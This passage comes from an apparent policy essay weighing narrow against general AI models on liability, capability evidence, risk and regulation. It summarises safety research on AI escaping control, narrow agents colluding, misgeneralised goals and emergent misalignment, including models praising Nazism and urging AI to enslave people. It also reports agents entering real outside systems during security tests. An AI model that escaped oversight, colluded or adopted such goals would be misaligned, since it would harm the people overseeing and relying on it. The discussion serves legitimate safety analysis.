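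Some insurers prefer not to cover harm caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company may therefore wrongly believe that its policy covers its chatbot's mistakes.

### Finding who is responsible

The loan refusal is easy to trace if the lender kept its records. An investigator can enter the same data into the same version of the model and get 16, then correct the debt and get 24. The model worked as intended, but the credit agency supplied a wrong figure. The lender may share the blame if it ignored a complaint.

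Suppose a mortgage broker asks a general-purpose AI agent to recommend which applicants to accept. One company trained the model, a second wrote the software that turns it into an agent, and a third supplies its web search. The agent finds a news story about a bankrupt person with the same name as an applicant and saves a note that the applicant is bankrupt. A week later, it recommends refusing the applicant.

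The search company could say that it returned a genuine article. The model's developer could say that its terms forbid using the model for credit decisions. The software company could say that the broker switched off a confirmation step, and the broker could say that it had no way of checking. Running the agent again may not settle the argument, because the model can give a different answer each time, its developer may have updated it, and the article may have disappeared. An investigator would need a record of the instructions, the model version, every search, every page the agent read and every note it saved, and four companies may hold parts of that record.

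The Product Liability Directive deals with this fairly well for the harms it covers. The maker of a product and the maker of a defective part can both be liable for the whole loss, so an injured person can claim the full amount from either one and leave the companies to divide the cost. The refused mortgage is a financial loss, so the directive does not apply to it.

Legislators could extend this idea by making anyone who uses an agent to make decisions about people liable to those people for the result. The applicant would then need to prove only that the broker's decision was wrong. The broker could recover the money from its suppliers, and would have good reason to demand proper records before buying. This would remove much of the narrow model's advantage for the applicant, though not for the broker. It would not help victims of someone like the unidentified person behind the August 2026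 hacking campaign, because they cannot sue a person they can't find.

Good records also have to reach someone independent. Government departments held nearly all the evidence about Robodebt, and officials misled the Ombudsman about whether the scheme was lawful.

### Repair and deterrence

All of these remedies come after the harm, and some harm cannot be repaired. By July 2017, the minister responsible for Robodebt knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families partly blamed the scheme. Dutch authorities placed more than 1,000 children of parents affected by the benefits affair outside their homes between 2015 and 2020, according to Statistics Netherlands, which could not establish that the affair was the cause. A disaster that killed millions of people might leave no court to hear the claims and no company able to pay them.

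Supporters of liability reply that it also prevents harm, because companies take more care when they expect to pay. BEUC argues that explanations and complaints prevent harm too, because they discourage companies from using unfair criteria that would otherwise stay hidden. The legal scholar Herbosch (2026) thinks that targeted safeguards such as good documentation and clear accountability can make AI much safer while hindering innovation little. Others would use liability without proof of fault to slow the development of general AI itself.

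Liability deters companies more when more victims can get compensation. Suppose a product has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing €10 million of harm, and a €200,000 safeguard would prevent it. If the company expects to compensate everyone, its expected cost without the safeguard is €500,000, so it buys the safeguard. If only a quarter of the victims get through all six steps, the expected cost falls to €125,000, and it is cheaper for the company to leave the danger in place.

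Deterrence is weaker for governments, since taxpayers rather than the officials responsible paid for Robodebt. It is also weak for the largest disasters, because a company with €50 million can lose no more than that, whether its product does €50 million of damage or €10 billion. Compulsory insurance would restore some of the incentive to prevent harm, because insurers would charge more for more dangerous products, but only for damage up to the largest sum they are willing to cover.

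## Can narrow models do the work of general ones?

Better defences and remedies help whichever kind of AI developers build, but paying for narrow models instead of general ones makes sense only if the narrow models can do the work. That depends on whether developers can make strong narrow models without making a general one first, and on how well those models perform.

At present, most specialised models start out as general ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best models for mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking, and that developers usually specialise a model by adapting a general one. There are four main ways to make a specialised model:

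| Method | What the developer does | Does it need a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Trains a new network on data from one domain | No |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training a general model on data from one domain | Yes, and the result usually keeps many general abilities |
| Distillation | Trains a small new network to imitate a larger model on the chosen task | Usually, as the teacher |
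| Pruning | Deletes parts of a general model and retrains what is left | Yes, as the raw material |

### Why a narrow skill may need broader training

Michaud and colleagues tested small neural networks on an artificial puzzle. Each input is a row of ones and zeros. The first few digits are switches, and each switch stands for a fixed set of positions among the remaining digits. If one switch is on, the network has to determine whether its set contains an odd or even number of ones. If several are on, it has to do the same for all their sets combined. The network isn't given the positions that belong to each switch.

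Suppose switch A covers the first three digits, switch B covers the next three, and the digits are 100110. A's digits contain one 1, so its answer is odd, and B's contain two, so its answer is even. With both switches on, the digits contain three 1s, so the answer is odd. A network that can already solve A and B doesn't need to count again, because the total is odd whenever exactly one of the two answers is odd.

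The main experiment had four switches, each covering four of 64 digits, so the combined puzzle depended on 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four simple puzzles and the combined one. Twenty-seven learned the combined puzzle within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

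Odd-or-even puzzles are hard to learn gradually, because a network that knows 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. If its training includes the simple puzzles, a network can find the positions four at a time. One explanation is that the network's first layer then works out the four simple answers and the next layer combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, even when both had about the same number of weights.

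Real skills may build on one another in a similar way. A model for advanced mathematics might learn much faster if it also practised school algebra. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

The broader training also added only the four skills that made up the combined one, so the experiment shows that a narrow model may have to learn whatever its task builds on. For mathematics, that probably means a lot of other mathematics but no medieval history. The result would strongly support general models only if valuable work builds on skills from most areas of knowledge, which an artificial puzzle can't show.

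In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 37.5 million weights, from scratch on a single engineering problem, the bending and fatigue of rotating shafts. On new problems of the same kind, all its answers passed automatic checks of their structure and numbers, although at the hardest level 15 per cent did not stop where they should have. When asked about other subjects, the model produced repetitive nonsense.

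This is good evidence that a very small model can learn a well-defined job without any general training. But the 60,000 training problems came from software that already solves them, so the result is weak evidence that such a model is worth having. Leitão Filho and colleagues also did not compare the model with a general one fine-tuned on the same problems, or ask engineers to judge its answers.

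### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Extracting a narrow model from a general one would be easy if each skill had its own part of the network, because developers could delete the parts they didn't want. Michaud and colleagues tried removing neurons from networks that had learned two separate families of puzzles. They switched off each neuron in turn to see how much the error on one family's combined puzzle changed. Then they removed the neurons that mattered least and briefly retrained the rest.

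The two families were often entangled. The researchers removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore 98 per cent accuracy on the puzzle they wanted to keep, but they could often also recover some ability on the puzzle they wanted to remove. Entanglement varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

Regularisation, adding a penalty during training, solved the problem for these small networks. Each neuron's penalty was proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 counted as 5. This penalty disappears only when all the neuron's weights reach zero, so further training on the wanted puzzle tended to shut down whole neurons that didn't help with it. The researchers could then prune more heavily, and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

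They also compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch. One test was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97 per cent accuracy. To produce a network of a given size, pruning a larger one took fewer training examples than either alternative. Only pruning could reliably produce networks that accurate with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

The other test was to predict Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned a version of Meta's Llama with one billion weights and retrained it on Python files. This took much less data to reach a given accuracy at a given size than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a Llama with eight billion weights. Simple pruning followed by retraining also seemed more efficient than using the penalty. After enough retraining, removing random parts worked about as well as removing the least important ones, so they found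 no sign of a separate group of "Python neurons".

However, Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned Llama could do. Simple pruning was the most efficient way to make a small Python model, but in the puzzle experiments it often failed to remove unwanted skills. A small model that specializes in Python may therefore have other skills, which matters for safety as well as for classification. The researchers also say that their pruning method was basic and that they did not fully tune the language models.

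Some narrow models therefore depend on general ones, at least for now. A government that banned all general models would also stop developers from making narrow models out of them. If it banned only new general models, developers could still make many narrow models from each existing one. A ban would have much less effect on models like AlphaFold, which developers train directly on scientific data.

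It is less clear how strong the extracted models could become. If a general model is mainly a large collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to transfer the ones they want. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if its abilities come from one general method of reasoning, an equally strong narrow model could be hard to make.

### What the comparisons found

General-purpose models did better than specialised ones on a difficult test of laboratory science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions come with experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and the model has to work out what it supports. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 per cent correct, and the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent. Google's Gemini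 4 Argon came first with 54.9 per cent.

The most common mistake was misreading a figure, for example by taking the wrong value from a curve. Scientific knowledge was often not the main difficulty, so specialised training on scientific facts might do little to prevent these mistakes.

All four specialised models belong to one family, Intern, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size, training or settings. At least one of the four, Intern-S1-Pro from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a general model with a trillion weights that solves competition mathematics and writes software. The test therefore compared general models that had extra science training with other general models.

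*Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the general model of that name with Biology-Instruction, a model specialised in DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 over 21 tasks, and the specialist averaged 39.24. Both learned from the same biological data, though Intern-S1-Pro's developers had reworded it to read more fluently. The specialist scored higher on four tasks, including sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scored 63.09 to Intern-S1-Pro's 34.50.

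Zou and colleagues conclude that general reasoning helps a model get more out of specialised data. That may be right, but Intern-S1-Pro is also far larger than the specialist, and two tasks account for almost half of its lead. On one of them, predicting how brightly a protein glows, the specialist scored 2.57 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14. The specialist's score is so low that something may have gone wrong in its training.

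The specialist also did much better than the leading general models of the time. On the same set of biological tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0, each less than a third of the specialist's score. General ability was not much use here without the right data.

A smaller model beat a leading general one on neuroscience questions. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) used software to turn a textbook into about 20,000 linked facts, such as that a brain region called the substantia nigra produces dopamine. They made questions by chaining these facts, and trained a model with 14 billion weights on chains of one or two. On multiple-choice questions with longer chains, the model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8 percentage points for three facts, 4.7 for four and 5.8 for five.

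Gemini had no special training in neuroscience, and Stephen and Jha expect that a leading model would improve with the same training. They also caution that they tested only multiple-choice questions based on one book. The test probably favoured their model, because the training questions came from the same collection of facts. They also started from a general model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which scored 78.1 per cent before the training and 89.5 per cent after it. Their result is a good argument for specialised training, but it doesn't show that neuroscience can do without general models.

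Stronger evidence for models that specialise from the start comes from political science. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) compared ways of sorting reports of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT, a model with 110 million weights that was trained on texts about armed conflict, got 79.3 per cent right. A somewhat larger general model, which Meher fine-tuned on reports that people had already sorted, got 75.5 per cent, and a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion weights got 72.4 per cent.

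The two best models were almost equally good at recognising bombings and kidnappings. ConfliBERT's advantage was much larger for three rare types of attack that made up less than 2 per cent of the total. For hijackings, ConfliBERT scored 0.70 and the fine-tuned general model scored 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

Meher also tested six general chat models on a sample of 2,000 attacks, giving them only written instructions. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 65.9 per cent right, compared with 79.7 per cent for ConfliBERT. Better instructions and worked examples would probably have narrowed the gap, and none of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026.

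In biology, neuroscience and conflict research, training on examples of the task made a big difference to how well both specialised and general models performed, so a fair comparison has to give both kinds the same examples.

### When breadth should help

A mathematical result helps explain when broader training is an advantage. Any model treats some situations as the same and makes the same predictions for them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves that a model's lowest possible error is the sum of the error from randomness that no model could predict and the error from lumping together situations that call for different predictions. The second part is zero only if the model tells apart all the situations that need different predictions for its tasks.

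Suppose a model treats two medicines as the same, although patients take one daily and the other weekly. If the two are equally common, the model's best prediction for the next word gives "daily" and "weekly" a 50 per cent chance each, which adds one bit to its error each time. If its training texts don't include how often to take either medicine, treating them as the same doesn't increase its training error, and the problem appears only when somebody asks about the dose.

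Dalla Riva also proves that training on more kinds of task can add to the distinctions a model needs but never removes any. This gives a general model an advantage over a narrow one only when people use the models for something that depends on a distinction the narrow training did not require. If a model can't make a distinction in any context, no prompt can restore it, but more training can.

The theorem describes the best possible predictions, but real models have limited capacity. Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that a specialist will do better in its own domain than a general model of the same size, because it uses all its capacity there. They assume that the domains are largely independent, which was not true of the odd-or-even puzzles. Dalla Riva shows that when complexity is penalized, the best model drops distinctions that improve its predictions only slightly. A general model might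 lose rare distinctions this way while a specialist keeps them. This would fit ConfliBERT's lead on hijackings, although nobody designed that comparison to test the explanation.

### Using both together

OpenAI's protein designs of November 2026 came from both general and narrow models. The GPT-6 models worked out the designs, but specialised protein models supplied the sequences for the laboratory test and picked the candidates. The result shows that a general model can do useful work in a field where narrow models are strong, but not that it can replace them.

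It is also unclear how much GPT-6 added. Researchers could test this by giving the same specialised models to a human protein engineer. If the engineer did as well as GPT-6, the general model would mainly be saving labour. Researchers could also have GPT-6 do the whole job without the specialised models, which would be unnecessary for this kind of design if it did as well alone.

Leitão Filho and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which a general model passes each question to the right narrow model. The narrow models would provide the answers, but somebody would still have to build the general one. For simple requests, people could choose the narrow model themselves, as they already choose between a calculator and a map. That is harder when a request needs several narrow models and someone has to combine their results.

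### What each approach costs

Narrow models usually need much less computation to run. Intern-S1-Pro uses about 22 billion of its weights to process each fragment of text, 200 times as many as ConfliBERT has in total. The difference is even larger when a general model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

Building a narrow model can take more time and computing power than adapting a general one. Meher fine-tuned the general model in about four hours on a single chip, whereas ConfliBERT's developers needed clusters of chips for much longer. The extra accuracy might be worth that effort for a researcher who studies hijackings, but it would not be for one who studies bombings. Both models also needed records of about 170,000 attacks that people had already sorted by type, which few organisations have.

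The choice then depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose a company could spend $20,000 on a narrow model that sorts documents for $0.0001 each, or pay $0.01 per document for a general model with no set-up cost. The narrow model becomes cheaper after about two million documents. If it also makes ten fewer mistakes per hundred documents, and each mistake costs $1 to correct, the break-even point falls to about 182,000 documents. A charity with 5,000 documents would still do better with the general model. A company with 50 different small tasks would too, because it would have to pay the set-up cost 50 times.

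A general model's developer can spread the cost of training over many customers and uses. Narrow models made by pruning a general model therefore look cheap if the general model already exists, but very expensive if someone has to train it just to prune it. Comparisons of cost per task leave out the value of automating whole jobs, which some people think will determine which kind of model dominates the market.

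### Which tasks suit narrow models

Narrow models do best when the inputs and outputs have a fixed form, there are plenty of good examples, and people can check the answers. Predicting protein structures, sorting incident reports and forecasting the weather all fit this description. Leitão Filho and colleagues note that the specialised model GraphCast outperformed traditional numerical systems at weather forecasting. A high volume of work strengthens the case for a narrow model because it spreads the cost of building it.

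Narrow models are poor substitutes for general ones when nobody can predict what people will ask, or when the work combines several fields. In the test by Han and colleagues, 514 of the 1,116 questions involved more than one of the three sciences. A model that knew only chemistry would lack some of the knowledge needed for many of them. A narrow model would also lack some of the skills needed to read a contract, check the figures in a spreadsheet and write to the supplier.

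Expert reasoning within one subject, such as neuroscience or tax law, is the most uncertain case. Existing comparisons can't settle it because the models differ in several ways at once, including their size, their training data and how closely that data resembles the test.

A better experiment would compare three models of the same size on one subject. Researchers would train one from scratch on the subject and the skills it builds on. They would fine-tune a general model on the same material. They would also prune a larger general model to the same size, retrain it, and check that it had lost its unrelated abilities. Independent experts would write the test, with open-ended questions and material from outside the training data. Leitão Filho and colleagues call comparing training from scratch with fine-tuning a priority for their work.

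If the model trained from scratch did as well as the fine-tuned one, developers could build models for that subject without any general model. If only the pruned model did as well, people could use narrow models, but someone would first have to build a general one. If both did worse, the model in use would seem to need general abilities, at least at that size. The researchers should also test the strongest general model available and record the cost per correct answer, since most buyers would consider that alternative. They would have to repeat the experiment in other subjects, because a result for neuroscience might not hold for tax law.

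## Are narrow models less dangerous?

Even where a narrow model can do the work, choosing it for safety makes sense only if it does less harm than a general one. Whether it does depends on the kind of harm. Misuse means a person deliberately uses a system to hurt others. An accident happens when a system fails at a job its user gave it in good faith. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their interests. Harm can also come from many systems interacting, when each does what its owner wants but the combined result is bad for other people.

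### Misuse of biological design models

Biological design models work with proteins, genes or small molecules. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but some could also help a person make a disease or a poison more dangerous. That danger comes from the model's subject, so a model can pose it even if it can do nothing else.

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading biological AI tools for possible misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (to be assessed case by case). Bengio and colleagues' 2026 *International AI Safety Report* adds that eight of the 13 tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, so their developers can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

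Few biological AI models have documented safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading general language models. Of those language models, 95 per cent had a documented safeguard, such as a filter on their answers, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models and 3.2 per cent of the whole database. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reported less than 3 per cent for a set of more than 360 models.

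The figure is low partly because many of these models are harmless. A model that predicts whether a pill will dissolve hardly needs safeguards, so the share of the 13 "Red" tools that have them would be more informative. Epoch AI also did not test whether the safeguards work.

It is harder to build safeguards against misuse into narrow biological models than into general assistants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that narrow biological models cannot take intent into account or refuse a request. The developer of a general assistant can train it to decline plainly dangerous requests because users write them in ordinary language. A protein model receives a string of letters, which may be the same whether the user is a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, such as limits on who can use it.

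Narrow tools are partly protected from misuse because they are hard to use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that many biological tools require expertise in both biology and computing. A general agent can lower that barrier by helping someone choose a tool, operate it and understand the results. It may also let experts do things they could not do before. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members build general agents, therefore wants evaluators to test agents and biological tools together. If the group is right, limiting general agents would also make narrow models harder to misuse, at least for people without training.

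Researchers disagree about the size of the danger. Peppin (2025) reviewed the research and concluded that it suggested no immediate risk from language models or biological tools. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that controlled studies and new tests suggested AI could help people develop weapons substantially more than the internet alone does, though they wanted larger studies to confirm this.

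### Accidents

A narrow model can fail badly when people use it for something slightly different from what it learned. *AI for Biologists* (2026) uses the term "knowledge boundary" for the range of inputs, tasks and conditions in which a model's outputs are reliable. Suppose a model learned to predict how mutations change a protein's stability using data from bacterial proteins. If a researcher enters a human protein, the model will still produce a precise-looking number, perhaps with no sign that it is unreliable. The review proposes standard descriptions of each model's limits, for researchers and for the AI agents that increasingly run these models on their behalf.

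Narrow agents can also learn the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a video-game agent earned a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. The researchers had specified the right goal, but an agent that ran to the end would have earned almost the same rewards in training.

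The game agent's mistake was harmless because it could only move around a game. A general agent that pursues the wrong goal might delete files or email customers. Narrowness limits the variety of accidents, but not how bad each one can be. A driverless car's software is much narrower than a chatbot, yet it can kill someone, and Robodebt did great damage using only simple averages.

Replacing a general system with narrow ones can also create new opportunities for accidents. A hospital that uses ten narrow models has to know the limits of all ten and make sure staff don't misread one model's output when they enter it into the next.

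### Loss of control

Narrow models have a clearer advantage in reducing the risk of losing control. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: goals, intelligence, and "affordances", meaning the actions available to it. Removing any one of them should prevent most of the danger. They propose an AI without goals. They also consider narrow agents, which have goals but limited intelligence and affordances.

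For example, a company could limit an agent that runs a drug-discovery robot even more tightly than Mateusz's laboratory assistant. The agent would learn only chemistry and laboratory work, and the robot would accept only a few commands, such as mixing and heating. Even if the agent came to resist being switched off, it would have no information about who could switch it off or how to mislead them. Bengio and colleagues think that developers who choose the domain carefully could be confident that such an agent could not escape by itself, even if it far outperformed people at its job.

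Having both limits is useful because either one can fail. General agents from several laboratories entered real outside systems during security tests in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and reports by CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) about models from Meta and Google. In Anthropic's cases, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If the same mistake were made with the drug-discovery agent, it would lack the skills to break into any system.

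The limit on intelligence works only if the model lacks the dangerous skills. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could make narrow agents by distilling a general model, or by having a safe general AI write the training data. Developers would then have to check what other skills the narrow agent had learned, since the small networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned often kept skills the researchers wanted to remove.

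How dangerous a narrow model is also depends on its domain. Bengio and colleagues warn that a narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. This is hard to imagine for the chemistry agent, but not for one that specialises in AI research.

Their other caveat is that narrow agents could collude. One might be good at persuasion and another at programming, and together they would have skills that neither had alone. Nobody would need to program them to cooperate, because cooperating would be rational if working together at people's expense made it easier for both to achieve their goals. This argument is theoretical and assumes that the agents can affect one another. To keep narrow agents safe, engineers therefore have to limit what passes between them as well as what each can do.

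### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Petrol prices provide some evidence about how narrow systems interact. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster reactions to competitors. About 20 per cent of stations changed in at least two such ways within a four-week period.

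Because stations that adopted the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, the researchers estimated its effect using how widely each brand's stations had adopted it. In a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) report that adoption raised profit margins by about 15 per cent. Stations with no local competitors gained nothing, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just making stations more efficient.

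In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent, enough to turn a margin of 10 cents a litre into nearly 14. Stations in these places also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. A station that cuts its price can win extra customers until its competitor responds, so it has little reason to cut if the response will come within minutes.

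The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. They also knew of no direct evidence that any petrol company or software firm had behaved anti-competitively. But experiments support the same conclusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews studies in which separate learning programs, given only their own past profits, settled on prices above the competitive level. This depends partly on the programs' design, such as whether they also learn from what they would have earned at other prices.

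Even simpler programs can keep prices high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies software that estimates how customers respond to prices and then picks the most profitable price. If the estimate relies on a wrong model of demand, prices can end up too high even if no program punishes another for cutting its price. Suppose two neighbouring stations happen to raise their prices at the same time. Few drivers switch, because neither station has become cheaper than the other. A program that considers only its own station's price will estimate that drivers hardly care about price, and may raise it again.

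General models can cause the same problem. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices and kept them above the competitive level without being told to collude. Making a model narrow doesn't prevent this harm, although it may make the harm easier to find. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that respond to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. Catching these programs matters because competition law generally requires an agreement between companies, and the programs can keep prices high without one.

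The petrol study shows that harmful coordination doesn't require general intelligence, or even messages between the systems. It gives weaker support to the worry that agents could combine their skills to escape control, because the pricing programs did only what their owners had allowed.

### Is talking a narrow task?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that many supposedly narrow tasks need general intelligence. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a proposal to build a very persuasive AI that would talk only to politicians, to convince them to ban dangerous AI. To succeed, the AI would have to predict how people might react to each thing it could say, and find the rare path through the conversation that changes their minds. An AI that understood people that well could use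 that understanding for other purposes. In the website's analogy, nobody should be surprised if an AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

This objection is more convincing for some tasks than for others. In chess, a narrow task does produce a narrow system, because the rules are fixed and everything that matters is on the board. A program can beat every human player without any representation of people.

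Driving is a broader task. A driverless car has to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road, and it may need to understand a police officer's hand signals. Its model would probably also work in a car of a different color, and perhaps in a van. But it needs to predict people's movements only a few seconds ahead, which doesn't require knowing what they believe or how to deceive them. The task becomes less narrow if the car has to handle every rare situation, such as an officer explaining a detour in words.

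Persuasion through open conversation is broader still, because people can bring up anything. The objection is right in this case. A system that could change the mind of almost any politician would need to know about politics, personal relationships and much else, and persuasion is one of the skills that would help an AI escape control. But a charity could persuade donors with a much simpler program that chooses which of 20 prepared letters to send to each of them. That program can be narrow because it has only 20 possible outputs.

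A task's name is therefore a poor guide to how narrow the task is. Better guides are how varied its inputs and outputs are and how much a system must know about people to do it well. Restricting a system to text output does not by itself make it narrow, since writing the text may still require very general abilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that narrow tasks are rarely important enough to change the world. They point out that ChatGPT, not the chess computer Deep Blue, made people expect a big economic change. They are mainly interested in tasks that could stop other developers from building superintelligence, and narrow models don't look promising for that. Narrow models can still be valuable in medicine and science, where predicting protein structures has already been very useful.

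### When narrow training changes a general model

A general model trained for a narrow job stays general, and the training can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. When training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers to many kinds of questions, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20 per cent of the time, which the original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or called for AI to enslave people. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned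 answers was about 50 per cent.

The researchers repeated the training with different data to find the cause. Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user in the example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore think that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, not just their content. They also produced the effect with lists of numbers from a model they had told to be evil. These lists often included numbers such as 666. The effect was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

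Later studies found that the effect is real but varies a lot. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with two random seeds each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect with both seeds. They also noted that the original 20 per cent came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

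The type of training data matters as well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest then reduced the rate to between 20 and 25 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues tracked a model with 32 billion weights and concluded that its skill at the task and its misalignment were too closely connected for this to work. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually worked. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. They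 tested more models, so their result is probably the better guide. But they found the safe stopping points by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code, and a company that doesn't know its data are bad would have no reason to train one.

The effect is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers.

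These experiments show that a fault in data about one subject can affect a general model's answers about many others. They don't show that all specialised training makes general models dangerous, since the training data were usually harmful in some way. A fault can't spread in the same way in a model trained on only one subject. If somebody trained the small engineering model of Leitão Filho and colleagues on wrong answers about rotating shafts, it would give bad advice about shafts, but it couldn't give a coherent answer about whether AI should rule people.

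### Which harms narrowness reduces

The advantages of narrowness therefore apply mainly to models that can do only one kind of work, and much less to general models that companies have restricted to it.

| Harm | Narrow model | General model restricted to one job |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Depends on the subject, and can be serious in biology | Also includes anything people can do by getting past the restrictions |
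| Accident | Fewer kinds of failure, but each can still be severe | Faults can also come from training on unrelated subjects |
| Loss of control | Unlikely if the model lacks dangerous skills and can take few actions | Depends mostly on whether the restrictions hold |
| Interaction | Can happen, as with petrol prices | Can happen, as in experiments with pricing agents |

Narrowness does most to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. People who worry mainly about that risk therefore have good reason to prefer narrow models, except in fields such as hacking, persuasion and AI research. Narrowness also makes accidents less varied and easier to test for. By itself, it does not make a dangerous biological model safe or stop pricing programs from keeping prices high. Preventing those harms requires controls on who can use the most dangerous models and tests of how systems behave together.

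## Where a law could draw the line

A legislature that wants to limit general models and leave narrow ones alone needs a definition that inspectors and courts can apply. It could define the restricted systems by the computation that goes into them, by what they can do, by a combination of properties, or by one especially dangerous ability.

### Counting computation

Computation is the easiest of these to measure. Before starting a training run, developers know roughly how many operations it will take, and the biggest runs need specialised chips that only a few companies make. *Keep the Future Human* therefore proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, partly enforced by security features in the chips. Its worked example sets the caps at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system.

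The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold but doesn't require anyone to stop training. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may also contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less dangerous. A 2025 US Senate bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the tracking site Congress Docket, the bill would set up a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

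Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in ordinary training. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a cluster of 100,000 performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

| Threshold | With 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU duties) | 289 days | 2.9 days |
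| 10²⁶ (2025 Senate bill) | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ (Aguirre's training cap) | 79 years | 289 days |

Aguirre's cap is practical to enforce because a university with 1,000 chips could not exceed it by accident, while a leading company could exceed it in less than a year. But the cap sorts models by size, which is only loosely related to breadth. Most narrow scientific models are small enough to be allowed, but so are many general ones.

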